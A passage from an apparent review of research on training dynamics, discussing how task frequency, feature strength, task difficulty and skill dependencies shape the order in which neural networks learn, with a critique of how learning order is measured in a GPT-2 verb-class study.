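utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A complex task divides its strength among many features, so each one has a lower utility. Suppose a simple task makes up 20% of the data and has one feature with a strength of 0.9, while a complex task makes up 60% and has five features with a strength of 0.2 each. The simple task's feature has a utility of 0.18 and each of the complex task's features has 0.12, so the network prioritizes the simple task even though the complex one is three times as common.

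The theorem describes which features the best possible network of a given size keeps, but Huang and colleagues expect training to add features in the same order. Learning time would then depend on both a feature's frequency and its strength, much as it depends on frequency and the number of exposures needed in the simpler model. They also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks inserted at set frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

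Inserted tasks also let researchers distinguish learning a task from memorizing its examples, which an exposure count alone can't do. *Copying Before Suppression* inserted a task into ordinary text at four different rates, then tested each checkpoint on names from the inserted examples and on names that had never appeared in them. If a model does well only on the first set, more exposures have helped it memorize particular names but not learn the task.

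### Synthetic data with equal frequencies

Wang and colleagues found that in natural text, a token's average learning time falls steadily as its frequency rises. Fully synthetic data can make every item equally common, and in their synthetic task, the model that saw all ten difficulty levels equally often still learned the easy levels first. Frequency therefore can't fully explain learning order.

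Differences in difficulty seem to be enough to produce a shared order, whereas the equally difficult outputs in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment were learned in no shared order across seeds. Both experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't show how much difficulty matters in ordinary text.

Even with equal frequencies, the definition of learning can also be misleading. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) examined Jian and Manning's claim that GPT-2 learns what verbs in a class have in common before it learns what is specific to each verb. The evidence was that GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs like "give" from verbs like "go" about 50 steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class.

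Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same two tests to simulated learners that only memorize. Each learner counts which words follow each of 71 verbs, and sees every verb equally often. It estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

(count + *k*)/(*n* + 1,000*k*)

where *n* is the number of words seen after that verb, 1,000 is the size of the vocabulary, and *k* controls how cautious the learner is. With a small *k*, a single observation changes the estimate a lot. With a large *k*, the estimate moves slowly.

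| *k* | Class differences first | Differences between single verbs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0% | 98–99% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

In the remaining simulations, the two appeared together or at least one never appeared. None of these learners represents classes, so the order can't show whether a learner started with general knowledge. The order comes partly from how the two tests measure distance. The test for classes is relative. A learner passes if verbs in different classes are farther apart than verbs in the same class, however small the distances. The test for single verbs is absolute and requires the average distance within a class to pass a fixed threshold. A cautious learner's estimates all stay close together at first, so it can pass the relative test long before the absolute one. The same pattern appeared when Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs more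 common than others.

### When frequency is part of the explanation

All of these controls aim to remove the effect of frequency, which isn't always right. Researchers often say that networks learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks instead prefer patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature or in the data we collect. If so, these controls would remove the cause of the order we wanted to explain.

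The same difficulty applies to skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes several competing explanations of why models learn skills in order. One is that they learn the most frequently used skills first. Another is that some skills depend on others, which would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that models usually learn simple tasks before the composites built from them. These explanations are hard to separate because a skill that many others depend on is also used more often. For example, a model also practices addition when it solves problems that require adding and then multiplying. A dataset with equal numbers of addition, multiplication and two-step problems therefore contains twice as many additions as addition problems, and balancing the additions would mean removing either the simple problems or the two-step ones.
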